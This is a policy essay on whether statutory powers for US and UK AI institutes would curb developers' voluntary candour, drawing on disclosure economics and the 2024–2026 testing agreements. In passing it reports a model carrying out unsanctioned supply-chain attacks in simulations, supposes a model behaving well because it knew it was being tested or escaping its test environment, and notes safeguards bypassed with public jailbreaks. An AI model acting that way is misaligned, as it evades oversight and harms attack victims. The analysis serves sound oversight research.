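# Would enforcement powers end frontier developers' voluntary cooperation with AI institutes?

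## The institutes, the access they receive and the powers they lack

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both test models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They often test a model before its public release, using access that the developer grants voluntarily. Some people want legislation to back this arrangement. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid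 Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November, a House of Commons committee asked for legislation. Others worry that developers would share less information with an institute that had legal powers.

OpenAI's handling of its unreleased model Astra that August shows the choice a developer faces. On the 6th, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, reserve that label for a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI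 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, with the model still unreleased, OpenAI had firmly designated its cyber capabilities "critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI made the result public. It could instead have kept the result internal until it was more certain, or told an institute in confidence. It could also have limited disclosure to a chosen group, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 when it offered its Mythos model to around 40 companies and organisations, some of them within government (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*). If one of the bodies OpenAI told could have blocked Astra's release, OpenAI might not have told that body about an unconfirmed danger the morning after.

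### What an institute does with a model

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, gave the institute three jobs: evaluating models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations systematically assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Models do not pass or fail, and the paper gave the institute no responsibility for release decisions. Governments run evaluations partly because tests touching on national security need knowledge that companies do not have.

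The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million. But money and staff do not get either institute an unreleased model. Anyone can buy an account once a model is on sale, but to find a danger before then, an institute needs pre-deployment access, meaning the developer's permission to test the model before release. It also needs a version without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack if it refuses to try. And it needs someone at the company to explain odd results.

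Developers supply these things under voluntary agreements. Some, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024, are memoranda of understanding, which state the parties' intentions but which courts usually cannot enforce.

### Four goods that "access" covers

People on both sides of the debate tend to say "access" or "cooperation" for four separate things.

- Early access is a matter of dates. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the standards agency that houses it.
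- Depth of access is how much an institute gets beyond ordinary use, such as internal documents, staff time or versions without safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, NIST reported.
- Candour is a developer's willingness to tell an institute unfavourable things that it could have kept to itself. A private call to AISI about Astra on 7 August, before anyone there had asked, would have been an example.
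- Freedom to publish belongs to the institute. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute posted its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A law can require early access and depth fairly directly, by setting a date and listing materials. Candour is harder to require, because an official can only demand a document that he knows or suspects exists. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, since there is a record when a developer provides a model late but none when an engineer decides not to mention a worry. A study that counts models tested before release could therefore show strong cooperation while candour was declining, or weak cooperation while candour was improving.

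Publishing results can conflict with an institute's other functions. In its early months, AISI planned to publish only selected portions of its results and to withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material, according to a summary by the trade body techUK (2024). Developers presumably share more with an institute that keeps such material confidential, but the public learns less from it.

### A ladder of powers

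Enforcement powers are legal authority to demand information or access, to penalise a developer, or to restrict a model. "Giving AISI powers" can therefore mean very different things, listed here from weakest to strongest. A body with no powers works by agreement. At the next level, it can demand information, including documents, test results and answers to questions. Compelled access is a legal duty to let an institute test a model, without any power for the institute to refuse its release. Under binding approval, a model, or the developer's safety protocol for it, needs official consent before release. At the highest level, the body can fine a developer or order a model off the market. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, set out a coarser range, from self-regulation through enforcement by a supervisory authority to licences for deployment and perhaps for development.

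The table places the two institutes beside the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

| Power | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | No | Yes |
| Compel access for testing | No | No | Yes |
| Withhold consent to a release | No | No | No |
| Fine, or order withdrawal from the market | No | No | Yes |

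The AI Office can punish developers after the fact, but they don't need its consent to release a model. Evidence from Europe can therefore show how developers treat a body that may fine them, but not how they would treat one that approves releases.

CAISI's situation is more complicated than its column suggests. A 2026 executive order keeps the government's early preview of the most capable models "voluntary", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI. But evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and other parts of the government do use compulsion. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A developer may well wonder who else will learn what it tells CAISI. One remedy is a use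 limit, a legal rule that stops officials from using information given for safety purposes to punish whoever gave it.

### The argument that approval powers would silence developers

Proponents usually make this argument in a sentence or two. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the think tank wrote after convening people from industry, academia and civil society, held that AISI "should not become a regulator, as this trusted position would be undermined". Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

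- **A1.** An institute with binding approval can use what a developer tells it to delay or refuse a release.
- **A2.** The developer's lawyers will therefore vet what its staff tell the institute.
- **A3.** Vetted sharing is narrower: the developer hands over what the law requires and little else.
- **A4.** The developer also brings its models in later, once it has settled its own results and prepared its case.

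If all four hold, an institute with approval power learns less than one without it, and learns it later.

Whether A1 is true depends mostly on the wording of the statute. A strict limit on how officials may use confidential information would make A1 less likely to be true. But it would also leave approval with little meaning, because an official who learned of a danger in confidence would still have to consent to the release.

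If lawyers replaced engineers at meetings, or developers began answering only in writing, after institutes gained legal powers, that would support premise A2. Evidence that engineers at regulated firms still talk freely to their inspectors would count against it.

The best test of A3 would compare how one developer treats several bodies at once, some with powers and some without. If it gave AISI a model without safeguards but gave the AI Office only the paperwork that the Act requires, that would be good evidence for A3, while equal treatment would be evidence against it. Total disclosure is a poor measure because a new legal duty can increase the paperwork while firms volunteer less. Older fields in which firms report their own failings can help, since they have records of voluntary reports from before and after a change in the rules.

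If developers and institutes published the number of days between a model's handover and its release, that would settle premise A4. Drug regulation already gives some reason to doubt it. Drug companies work with regulators on clinical trial design, even though the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) draws this comparison at some length. A firm that needs consent loses more from a late refusal than from an early objection, so it has a motive to approach the regulator early, though that motive does not make it candid.

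The Tony Blair Institute's paper favoured binding risk-management and reporting duties for developers. It objected to AISI being the enforcer, not to enforcement itself.

### The argument that goodwill is a weak foundation

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, took the opposite view in the same year: testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". Part of its case concerns what a government can do about a dangerous model once it has found one. The part that concerns information runs as follows:

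- **B1.** Where no law obliges a developer to give access, the developer can refuse or withdraw it at will.
- **B2.** An institute in that position bargains weakly. It takes the models, the depth and the dates on offer, and cannot insist that the developer fix what it finds.
- **B3.** It also censors itself, softening or holding back findings that might annoy a developer.

If these hold, voluntary access delivers less than the list of tested models suggests.

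Few dispute the legal half of B1. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report published in November, found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. How often developers use their freedom to withhold these remains an open question. A long run of releases in which developers gave access, even to models they expected to test badly, would count against the premise in practice. Events in September 2026 support it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, and later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had finished with them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs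 a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The White House request is odd evidence, however, because the pressure came from a government, and a British duty to share might not have overridden an American instruction to wait.

The record on B2 is mixed. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had asked for. When AISI did get access, it could usually only prompt the model and could not see the training data. Both findings fit B2 well. But by October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were describing work with both institutes that relied on "deep system access", as Whittaker summarises in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, and CAISI now receives unguarded models without any statute requiring it. Access therefore seems to have deepened voluntarily. However,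 AISI can only advise a developer to reduce a risk and can do nothing if the developer declines, as the blogger oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. A documented case of a developer releasing a model over an institute's objection would be strong evidence for B2.

B3 is the hardest premise to test from outside. Evidence for it would be drafts that became milder after a developer read them, or former staff describing findings that never appeared. AISI's post on Astra is evidence against it, because the post named the model, gave an unflattering finding and came out while OpenAI was reportedly under instruction to keep newer models from AISI. A sceptic could answer that AISI had less to lose that week than usual. Secrecy also has innocent causes. AISI has written that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and Mint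 reports that its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. An outsider who sees a gap in the record therefore cannot tell whether AISI withheld a finding out of caution about weapons or to stay on good terms with the developer that gives it access.

The premises of the two arguments are compatible. The silencing argument applies only once approval is binding, while compelled access, a weaker power, would already meet much of the complaint about goodwill. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more than compelled access. In a July 2026 report, it asked for a regulator that could also set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Compelled access would already produce the findings, so the case for adding release conditions has to rest on the power to act on them.

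### Approving a developer's own safety protocol

The concern that developers would stop sharing information is strongest where an institute must approve safety protocols that developers write themselves. A safety protocol, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for, what result counts as too dangerous, and how the developer will respond to such a result.

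An institute that approves models can check a developer's claims by running the model, but one that approves protocols has much less to check them against. A protocol's quality depends on things only the developer knows, such as which threats its staff considered and dropped, or which safeguards failed in rehearsal. The reviewer needs the developer to disclose these, yet each is a possible reason to refuse approval.

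Requiring official approval would also give developers a reason to be vague. In August, "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to slow Astra down, under a threshold the company had written and applied itself. If official consent had depended on the same words, OpenAI's lawyers would have had reason to want a looser threshold when the protocol was being drafted, and a more favorable reading of the test results later.

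Enforcement powers would also make it harder for institutes to advise developers. The AI Security Institute considers its close relations with companies an asset because they let it support companies' safety decisions. A developer can show an adviser a half-finished protocol and ask what is wrong with it, but might hesitate to show the same draft to the body that will later rule on it. An institute that had suggested some of the wording would also end up judging its own work.

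Some campaigners would accept that risk. ControlAI, for example, proposes making AISI itself the regulator. The Commons committee prefers a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, with AISI supplying technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This separation would protect developers' candour with AISI only if they believed in it. If what they tell AISI can easily reach the regulator, careful lawyers will treat the two as one body, so the committee's design would need a limit on how the regulator may use information from AISI, or an equivalent safeguard.

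## Why a developer would share information with a body that can penalise it

Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled when a firm will reveal unfavourable facts about itself. The firms in these models mostly pollute, make products or sell shares, and none develops AI, but each must judge whether it would lose more by speaking or by keeping quiet. The silencing argument depends on how AI developers would answer the same question. In the economists' models, the answer depends on things an outsider can at least roughly estimate, such as the chance of an inspection or a new law.

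### Agreements signed under the threat of a law

A frontier developer that signs a memorandum of understanding with an institute gives up staff time and early copies of its models, though no law requires this. It may want the institute's help, or it may expect something worse if it refuses. Segerson and Miceli modelled the second motive among polluting companies in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and returned to voluntary agreements in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

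A regulator offers a polluter an agreement to cut its emissions. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may pass a law instead. The polluter will sign if the agreement would cost it less than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance of the law passing. If the law would cost £10 million and has a one-in-two chance of passing, the polluter will accept any agreement that costs less than £5 million. If the chance is one in ten, that limit falls to £1 million, so the regulator can only get a weaker agreement.

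Segerson and Miceli found that when there is a single polluter, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. Even a faint threat of legislation would produce an agreement, so its terms are better evidence of how well a government bargained than the fact that it was signed. If the same reasoning holds for AI, the British minister's refusal in August 2026 to rule out legislation helped AISI even without a bill, and developers can be expected to offer less when a law looks unlikely.

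When several firms face the same threat of legislation, each is also tempted to free-ride, because a firm that contributes nothing still escapes the law if the others cooperate well enough to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms in an industry still have reason to take part, so one developer's absence would not show that the threat had failed.

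Other economists have been less hopeful about voluntary agreements. Glachant (2004) modelled agreements that are not legally binding, with a legislature that the polluter can lobby. In the model, these agreements never achieved the best outcome for society, though they sometimes did better than the law the legislature would otherwise have passed. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones. AI memoranda are usually not legally binding either, so a developer could sign one to placate legislators and then share little information, unless the threat of a law continues after it signs.

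If a developer has been giving an institute more than it wanted to in the hope of avoiding legislation, it loses that reason to share extra once the law passes. It might then share only what the statute lists. This would look like premise A3 of the silencing argument, under which sharing narrows to what the law requires, but it could happen without lawyers vetting what the developer shares. It could also happen under a law that only compels access.

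### Keeping something in reserve

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) offers a way to maintain a threat after a law has passed. They proposed a pyramid of sanctions, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and, if the firm does not respond, moves up to a warning, then civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the loss of the firm's licence. If the firm starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down. Most regulation should happen through persuasion, which works because both sides know the regulator can escalate to the harsher sanctions.

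The proposal depends on repeated dealings. A firm that will meet the same regulator many times has reason to build a good record, and the regulator has reason to reward it. There are few frontier developers, and they release models often, so an institute could plausibly run such a scheme.

The pyramid, however, suits candour less well than compliance. A regulator can escalate only against conduct it sees, and concealment is hard to see. A firm may also worry that the regulator will use what it says at the bottom of the pyramid to justify escalating. Regulators could ease that worry, if firms believed them, by promising to escalate when a firm fails to fix a problem and never because it reported one.

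### What a firm pays for reporting itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that cannot afford to examine everyone. It examines each person or firm with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have done harm, so a wrongdoer who keeps quiet pays p × s on average. The authority also lets anyone who reports their own wrongdoing pay a fixed charge r and avoid examination. A wrongdoer will report if r is no greater than p × s.

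Kaplow and Shavell showed that the authority does best by setting r equal to p × s. The expected penalty for doing harm then stays the same, so the scheme deters as well as it did without confessions. But the authority saves the money it would have spent examining people who now confess. Those people also benefit, because they face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

When the model includes several kinds of harm, the authority most often examines people who report having done nothing, and does not examine those who admit to the worst acts. The penalty for an admitted act rises with the harm, up to a maximum.

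The developer's case differs in one obvious way. A company that finds a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model has usually done nothing wrong, and what it pays for speaking up is mostly delay. But delay can still stand in for r, and the various enforcement powers then pull in different directions:

- Inspections raise p, the chance that officials discover what the developer kept back.
- Fines raise s, the price of being caught.
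- Binding approval raises r, because an official can answer a disclosure by refusing consent.

If an institute gained only the power of binding approval, developers would have more to lose by being honest, but concealing information would be no riskier. The argument that enforcement powers would silence developers looks right in that case, but incomplete if the institute also gained inspectors and fines. Developers would then also have more to lose by concealing information, and that increase might be the larger one.

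Requiring approval for releases would also mean that developers faced the longest delays for disclosing the dangers officials most need to hear about. Kaplow and Shavell's authority can cap the penalty for people who confess to the worst acts, but a body that approves releases cannot easily cap the delay, because it ought to hold a model back longer when the finding is more dangerous.

Kaplow and Shavell also considered why many people in practice do not report their own violations. The reduction in the sanction may be too small. Some people underestimate the sanction or the chance of being caught, and some do not realise that they have broken a rule. Others have good reason to think that nobody will find out in their case. A developer may well be in that last position, because it knows which employees saw a test result, while officials may not know that anyone ran the test.

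### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds a dangerous capability in a model that it plans to release next month. If it tells the institute, it receives help worth 5 and suffers a delay costing 30, so disclosure costs it 25 overall. If it conceals the finding, officials discover this with probability p and impose a penalty of 100. The developer discloses when the expected penalty is greater than the cost of disclosing:

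100p > 30 − 5, or p > 0.25.

At p = 0.2, the developer's expected loss from concealment is 20, which is less than 25, so it withholds the information. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 30, so it shares the information.

Officials can lower the threshold instead of raising p. Suppose that 10 of the 30 comes from the weeks officials spend deciding whether to punish the developer for what it told them, and the other 20 from repairing the model. A use limit would remove the 10, while halving the whole delay would remove 15.

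| Change to the example | Cost of disclosing, after help | Developer discloses when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.25 |
| Use limit removes 10 of the delay cost | 15 | 0.15 |
| Officials halve the delay | 10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 25 | 0.125 |
| Finding is graver, so the delay costs 80 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Institute cannot delay or penalise | −5 | (discloses anyway) |

Either the use limit or the shorter delay would lead a developer facing p = 0.2 to disclose rather than conceal, even though the chance of detection is unchanged.

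The last row roughly describes CAISI and AISI. A developer loses nothing by talking to them and gains some help, so it talks. This argument for voluntary cooperation depends on the help being worth something. A developer with better testers than the institute's might place almost no value on that help, and a small worry about leaks would then be enough to keep it quiet. The row also assumes that the developer will not delay the model by choice. OpenAI did slow Astra, so a developer may bear the cost of delay whether or not it tells an institute. In that case, disclosure adds less to its costs than the other rows suggest, and approval powers would discourage candour less.

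The row for the graver finding is the most worrying. At p = 0.3, a developer would tell an approval body about the moderate danger but conceal the serious one, unless the penalty for concealment also rose with the danger.

### When silence counts as bad news

So far we have assumed that the official learns nothing from a developer's silence, but a suspicious official might learn a good deal from it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a customer or a regulator. The interested party may leave facts out but may not lie. Milgrom showed that the decision-maker will assume the worst about anything missing, so the interested party does best to disclose everything. He noted that his proof was essentially one Sanford Grossman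 had already given, and economists usually credit both men.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the reasoning with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, an observer would guess that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the guess for those still silent falls to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and this continues until nobody gains by hiding. Economists call this process unravelling.

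Unravelling is a reason to give AI institutes approval powers, and the silencing argument leaves it out. AISI can assume the worst about a missing test result, but the developer can still release the model. A body with binding approval could withhold consent until it saw the result. A developer with a mediocre result would then have good reason to share it, because the body would otherwise treat the developer as though it had failed.

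But Milgrom's proof requires the decision-maker to know when something is missing, and in practice an official rarely does. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye set out to explain why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Later economists took from him the explanation that a manager may have nothing to report and no way to prove it. Investors then can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

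When even a fairly small share of people have no information to disclose, many others can hide bad news by staying quiet. Suppose half of the same students never received a grade. The observer then judges silence less harshly, because it is often innocent. By Smith's formula, every student with a grade below about 2.83 stays quiet, or about 41 per cent of those with grades. If only a tenth had no grade, students with grades below about 2.48 would still stay quiet, or 24 per cent of those with grades.

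When an AI institute does not know which tests a developer has run, it cannot tell what the developer's silence means. A developer that says nothing about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon may have found a danger, or may never have tested for one. A dated list of the tests it ran, even without the results, would make its silence much easier to interpret. A law could require such a list, and officials could then ask for the missing results. But the list would not include an engineer's hunch that a test had missed something.

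Disclosing a lot of information can also mislead an official. In another version of Milgrom's game, the decision-maker has time to take in only some of the facts, and the interested party shows the most favourable ones. An institute with a few weeks to examine a model is in a similar position, even if the developer answers every question honestly.

Heavier penalties for concealment can make disclosure less frequent. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found this in a case where a seller who hides bad news must pay damages to the buyer if someone later exposes the concealment. Raising the damages, or the chance of exposure, led the seller to disclose less often. An earlier draft, Dye (2015), *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, explains why. A buyer who expects compensation will pay more for an item whose seller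 has said nothing, so silence becomes more profitable.

This result probably doesn't apply well to AI institutes. It depends on the victim of the concealment receiving the damages and adjusting the price in advance, whereas a fine for misleading an institute would normally go to the state. It also assumes that the damages are small enough, relative to the chance of exposure, for concealment to remain worthwhile. But it shows that penalties can weaken disclosure if they make people less suspicious of silence. An institute would make the same mistake as the buyer if it stopped asking awkward questions because the fines were large.

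### The test that a developer never runs

The invented example leaves out an option that may tempt a developer more than concealment. The developer could choose not to run the test, which would leave it with nothing to disclose or conceal.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this choice for manufacturers. A firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm announces good results and withholds bad ones. Its silence makes consumers only somewhat suspicious, because it may not have tested. If the law requires disclosure, the firm must also reveal bad results. Testing is then worth less to the firm, so it tests less and knows less about its product's risks. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better for society.

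Voluntary disclosure is better in their model if the extra good news it reveals is worth more than the bad news it leaves hidden, and if the extra tests are cheap enough. That seems unlikely for the dangers that AI institutes study. Learning more often that an AI model is harmless has some value, but the institutes exist mainly to find dangerous ones. The consumers in their model also bear the harm themselves and can buy less of a product they distrust, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the AI model the attacker used.

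Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information. He also found that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, who are in the developer's position, though buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. However, Dahm, Gonzalez and Porteiro (2016), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found that stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search for less information. The best policy may leave some selective reporting in place, and the best fine is not always the largest.

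Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer thinks a test has a one-in-five chance of finding the danger. If there is no penalty for concealment, a bad result costs it nothing, because it can ignore the result. At p = 0.2, it would conceal a bad result at an expected cost of 20, so running the test costs it 4 on average. At p = 0.3, it would disclose the result at a cost of 25, so running the test costs it 5 on average. Better detection leads the developer to disclose a bad result, but also gives it slightly more reason not to test.

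Reducing the developer's loss from disclosure has no such drawback. With the use limit from the table, the developer loses 15 from a bad result at either value of p, and its average loss from testing is 3. If officials halve the delay, that average falls to 2. Perhaps the best theoretical argument for use limits and quick reviews is that they encourage a developer both to test for problems and to report what it finds. But developers also have their own reasons to test, since a disaster after release would hurt them too, and for a careful company those reasons may easily outweigh an average loss of 4 or 5.

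Governments can also require particular tests, but Polinsky and Shavell give examples of what such rules miss. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A list of AI tests set by law would have similar gaps, and probably more of them, because nobody can write down in advance every dangerous thing a new model might do.

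Compelled access is a better answer to deliberate ignorance, because an institute with access to the model can run the test whether or not the developer wanted to know the result. The institute still needs enough staff and time, and it has to think of the test.

### Compelling access and compelling candour

A law can require a developer to deliver a named model, with its safeguards removed, 30 days before release. Officials will know whether the model arrived, and they can learn of its release from the news. So p, the chance of discovering a breach in the example, is close to 1, and any penalty above 25 is enough. If p were one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 500.

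Candour is usually much closer to that second case. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised that it was being tested. She mentions this to a colleague, they decide it is probably nothing, and nobody writes it down. The law could punish her for lying if an official asked her about it directly, but the official would have to know what to ask.

Legislators can still compel some unfavourable disclosures. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American drug rule that requires companies to report any animal-test finding that suggests "a significant risk for human subjects". Kaplow and Shavell cite a law under which a company can be fined, and its staff imprisoned, for failing to report a release of hazardous substances. A similar rule could oblige AI developers to report a test result above a set score, or a model that broke out of its test environment.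 These duties work best when legislators can describe the event beforehand and the event leaves a trace. The drug rule is harder to enforce because the company's own scientists must decide whether a finding suggests a significant risk.

If the theory is right, developers should generally provide early access to their models on time when a body can compel it, and less dependably when it cannot, especially if legislation looks unlikely. The depth of access should depend on what the law requires. A developer would hand over whatever the law lists, but it might offer less of everything else than it did when it still hoped to avoid a law.

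How much a developer shares is likely to depend much more on which powers a body has than on whether it has any. Firms are likely to volunteer bad news even to a body that can fine them if its officials often discover problems for themselves and reporting a problem does the firm little harm. But if officials can delay or refuse a product and seldom learn what a firm has kept back, firms are likely to volunteer less than they would to an adviser with no powers, and to be least open about the most serious problems.

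## The United States agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024, the US government announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Both companies agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

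Sixteen companies had already made general promises about AI safety to the Biden administration. FedScoop noted that the memoranda went further because they let officials examine the models.

### What the memoranda leave unknown

Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. NIST announced no end date and no minimum period of access before a release. It also did not say what each side must keep confidential, whether a company may review or block a publication, or how either side can leave.

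The institute published test results within weeks of each company's next major release, so the agreements must have allowed some publication, perhaps with the company's consent. The government had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026, so their terms were open to change.

The missing rules on publication matter more than the missing exit clause. If a company could veto a report, outsiders could not tell a clean result from a suppressed one. The lack of an exit clause may not matter much, because a company that wanted to leave could stop sending models.

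### California's bill and OpenAI's price

That same week, California's legislature was sending Governor Gavin Newsom a binding alternative, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, with penalties for breaking them. OpenAI, Meta and Google had written to Californian lawmakers with concerns about the bill, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his statement on the agreement, printed in SC Magazine, that "we think it's important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic's reporter took this as a dig at the bill.

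OpenAI may have signed to weaken the case for SB 1047, much as the polluter in Segerson and Miceli's model signs an agreement to avoid a law, but it also had reason to welcome a government tester whatever happened to the bill in California. It had disclosed around the start of August that an agreement was coming, as Dataconomy (2024) reported, and had struck a similar deal with the British institute in June. Critics were then accusing it of neglecting safety, because it had disbanded a team working on the control of "superintelligent" AI and several prominent employees had resigned.

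Hostility to SB 1047 explains Anthropic's signing even less well, because Anthropic had told Newsom the week before that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the signing, and OpenAI still gave both institutes its o1 model before releasing it in December.

The veto did not remove the threat of state legislation, however. In March 2025, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and proposed an exchange. Companies would work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a "reimagined" version of the institute. In return they would receive:

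- protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, with SB 1047 as the example;
- classified intelligence about threats to their models;
- an easier route to government contracts;
- strong protection for any information they shared.

Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws. He said more bluntly in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that escaping state rules should be one of a company's reasons for participating.

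So at least one developer saw access to its models as something to trade for relief from regulation. This makes it more reasonable to suspect that the developer had the same trade in mind in August 2024, though it does not prove it.

The one real strength of the proposal's design was that only participating companies would be exempt from state rules, so a company that left would face them again. This would have kept some pressure on developers after they signed, unlike the weak agreements in Glachant's and Lyon's models. But Lehane's outline set no minimum for what a participant had to share, so a company could have kept its exemption by supplying a model a few days before release and answering few questions.

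By July 2026 Congress had not passed a national framework, and OpenAI had changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and urged other states to copy them. He accepted that developers should face national requirements for audits, incident reports and security. He still wanted federal experts to test the models, with a stronger CAISI, and wanted states to stay out of highly technical reviews.

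OpenAI kept cooperating with CAISI while states were passing binding laws. This is only modest evidence against the prediction that developers share less once a law has passed, because the state laws gave CAISI no new powers and OpenAI still hoped to influence a federal law.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The American and British institutes tested both models and gave the developers their findings before release. They then published long technical reports with summaries, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

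Each institute ran its own tests. Its staff asked the model questions, gave it software tools and tasks to complete, and had experts watch it work. They began with practice tasks, fixed faults in the set-up that might limit the model's performance, and then ran the full set. They also tested several models already on sale, to learn how much the new one would add to what people could already do.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
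|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(For o1 on the apprentice-level tasks, NIST's summary has 36 per cent. The 46 per cent comes from the two institutes' technical report on o1 (2024), and the lower figure may be a slip carried over from the Sonnet summary.)

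Neither Sonnet nor o1 was much more capable overall than its rivals, though o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, the American testers found that Sonnet usually did much worse than human experts, but did better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given specialist software. AISI withheld its biology findings on both models.

Sonnet's least flattering results were on its safeguards, which American testers bypassed in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse). British testers could also bypass them routinely. Both institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness.

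Anthropic had these findings before it released Sonnet. The institutes wrote that nobody should treat their results as a judgement on whether the model was fit for release, so Anthropic did not overrule them by releasing it. Within a month of the launch, both institutes had published an embarrassing result about a company whose next model they wanted to test. This counts against premise B3 of the goodwill argument, which holds that institutes soften findings to keep their access.

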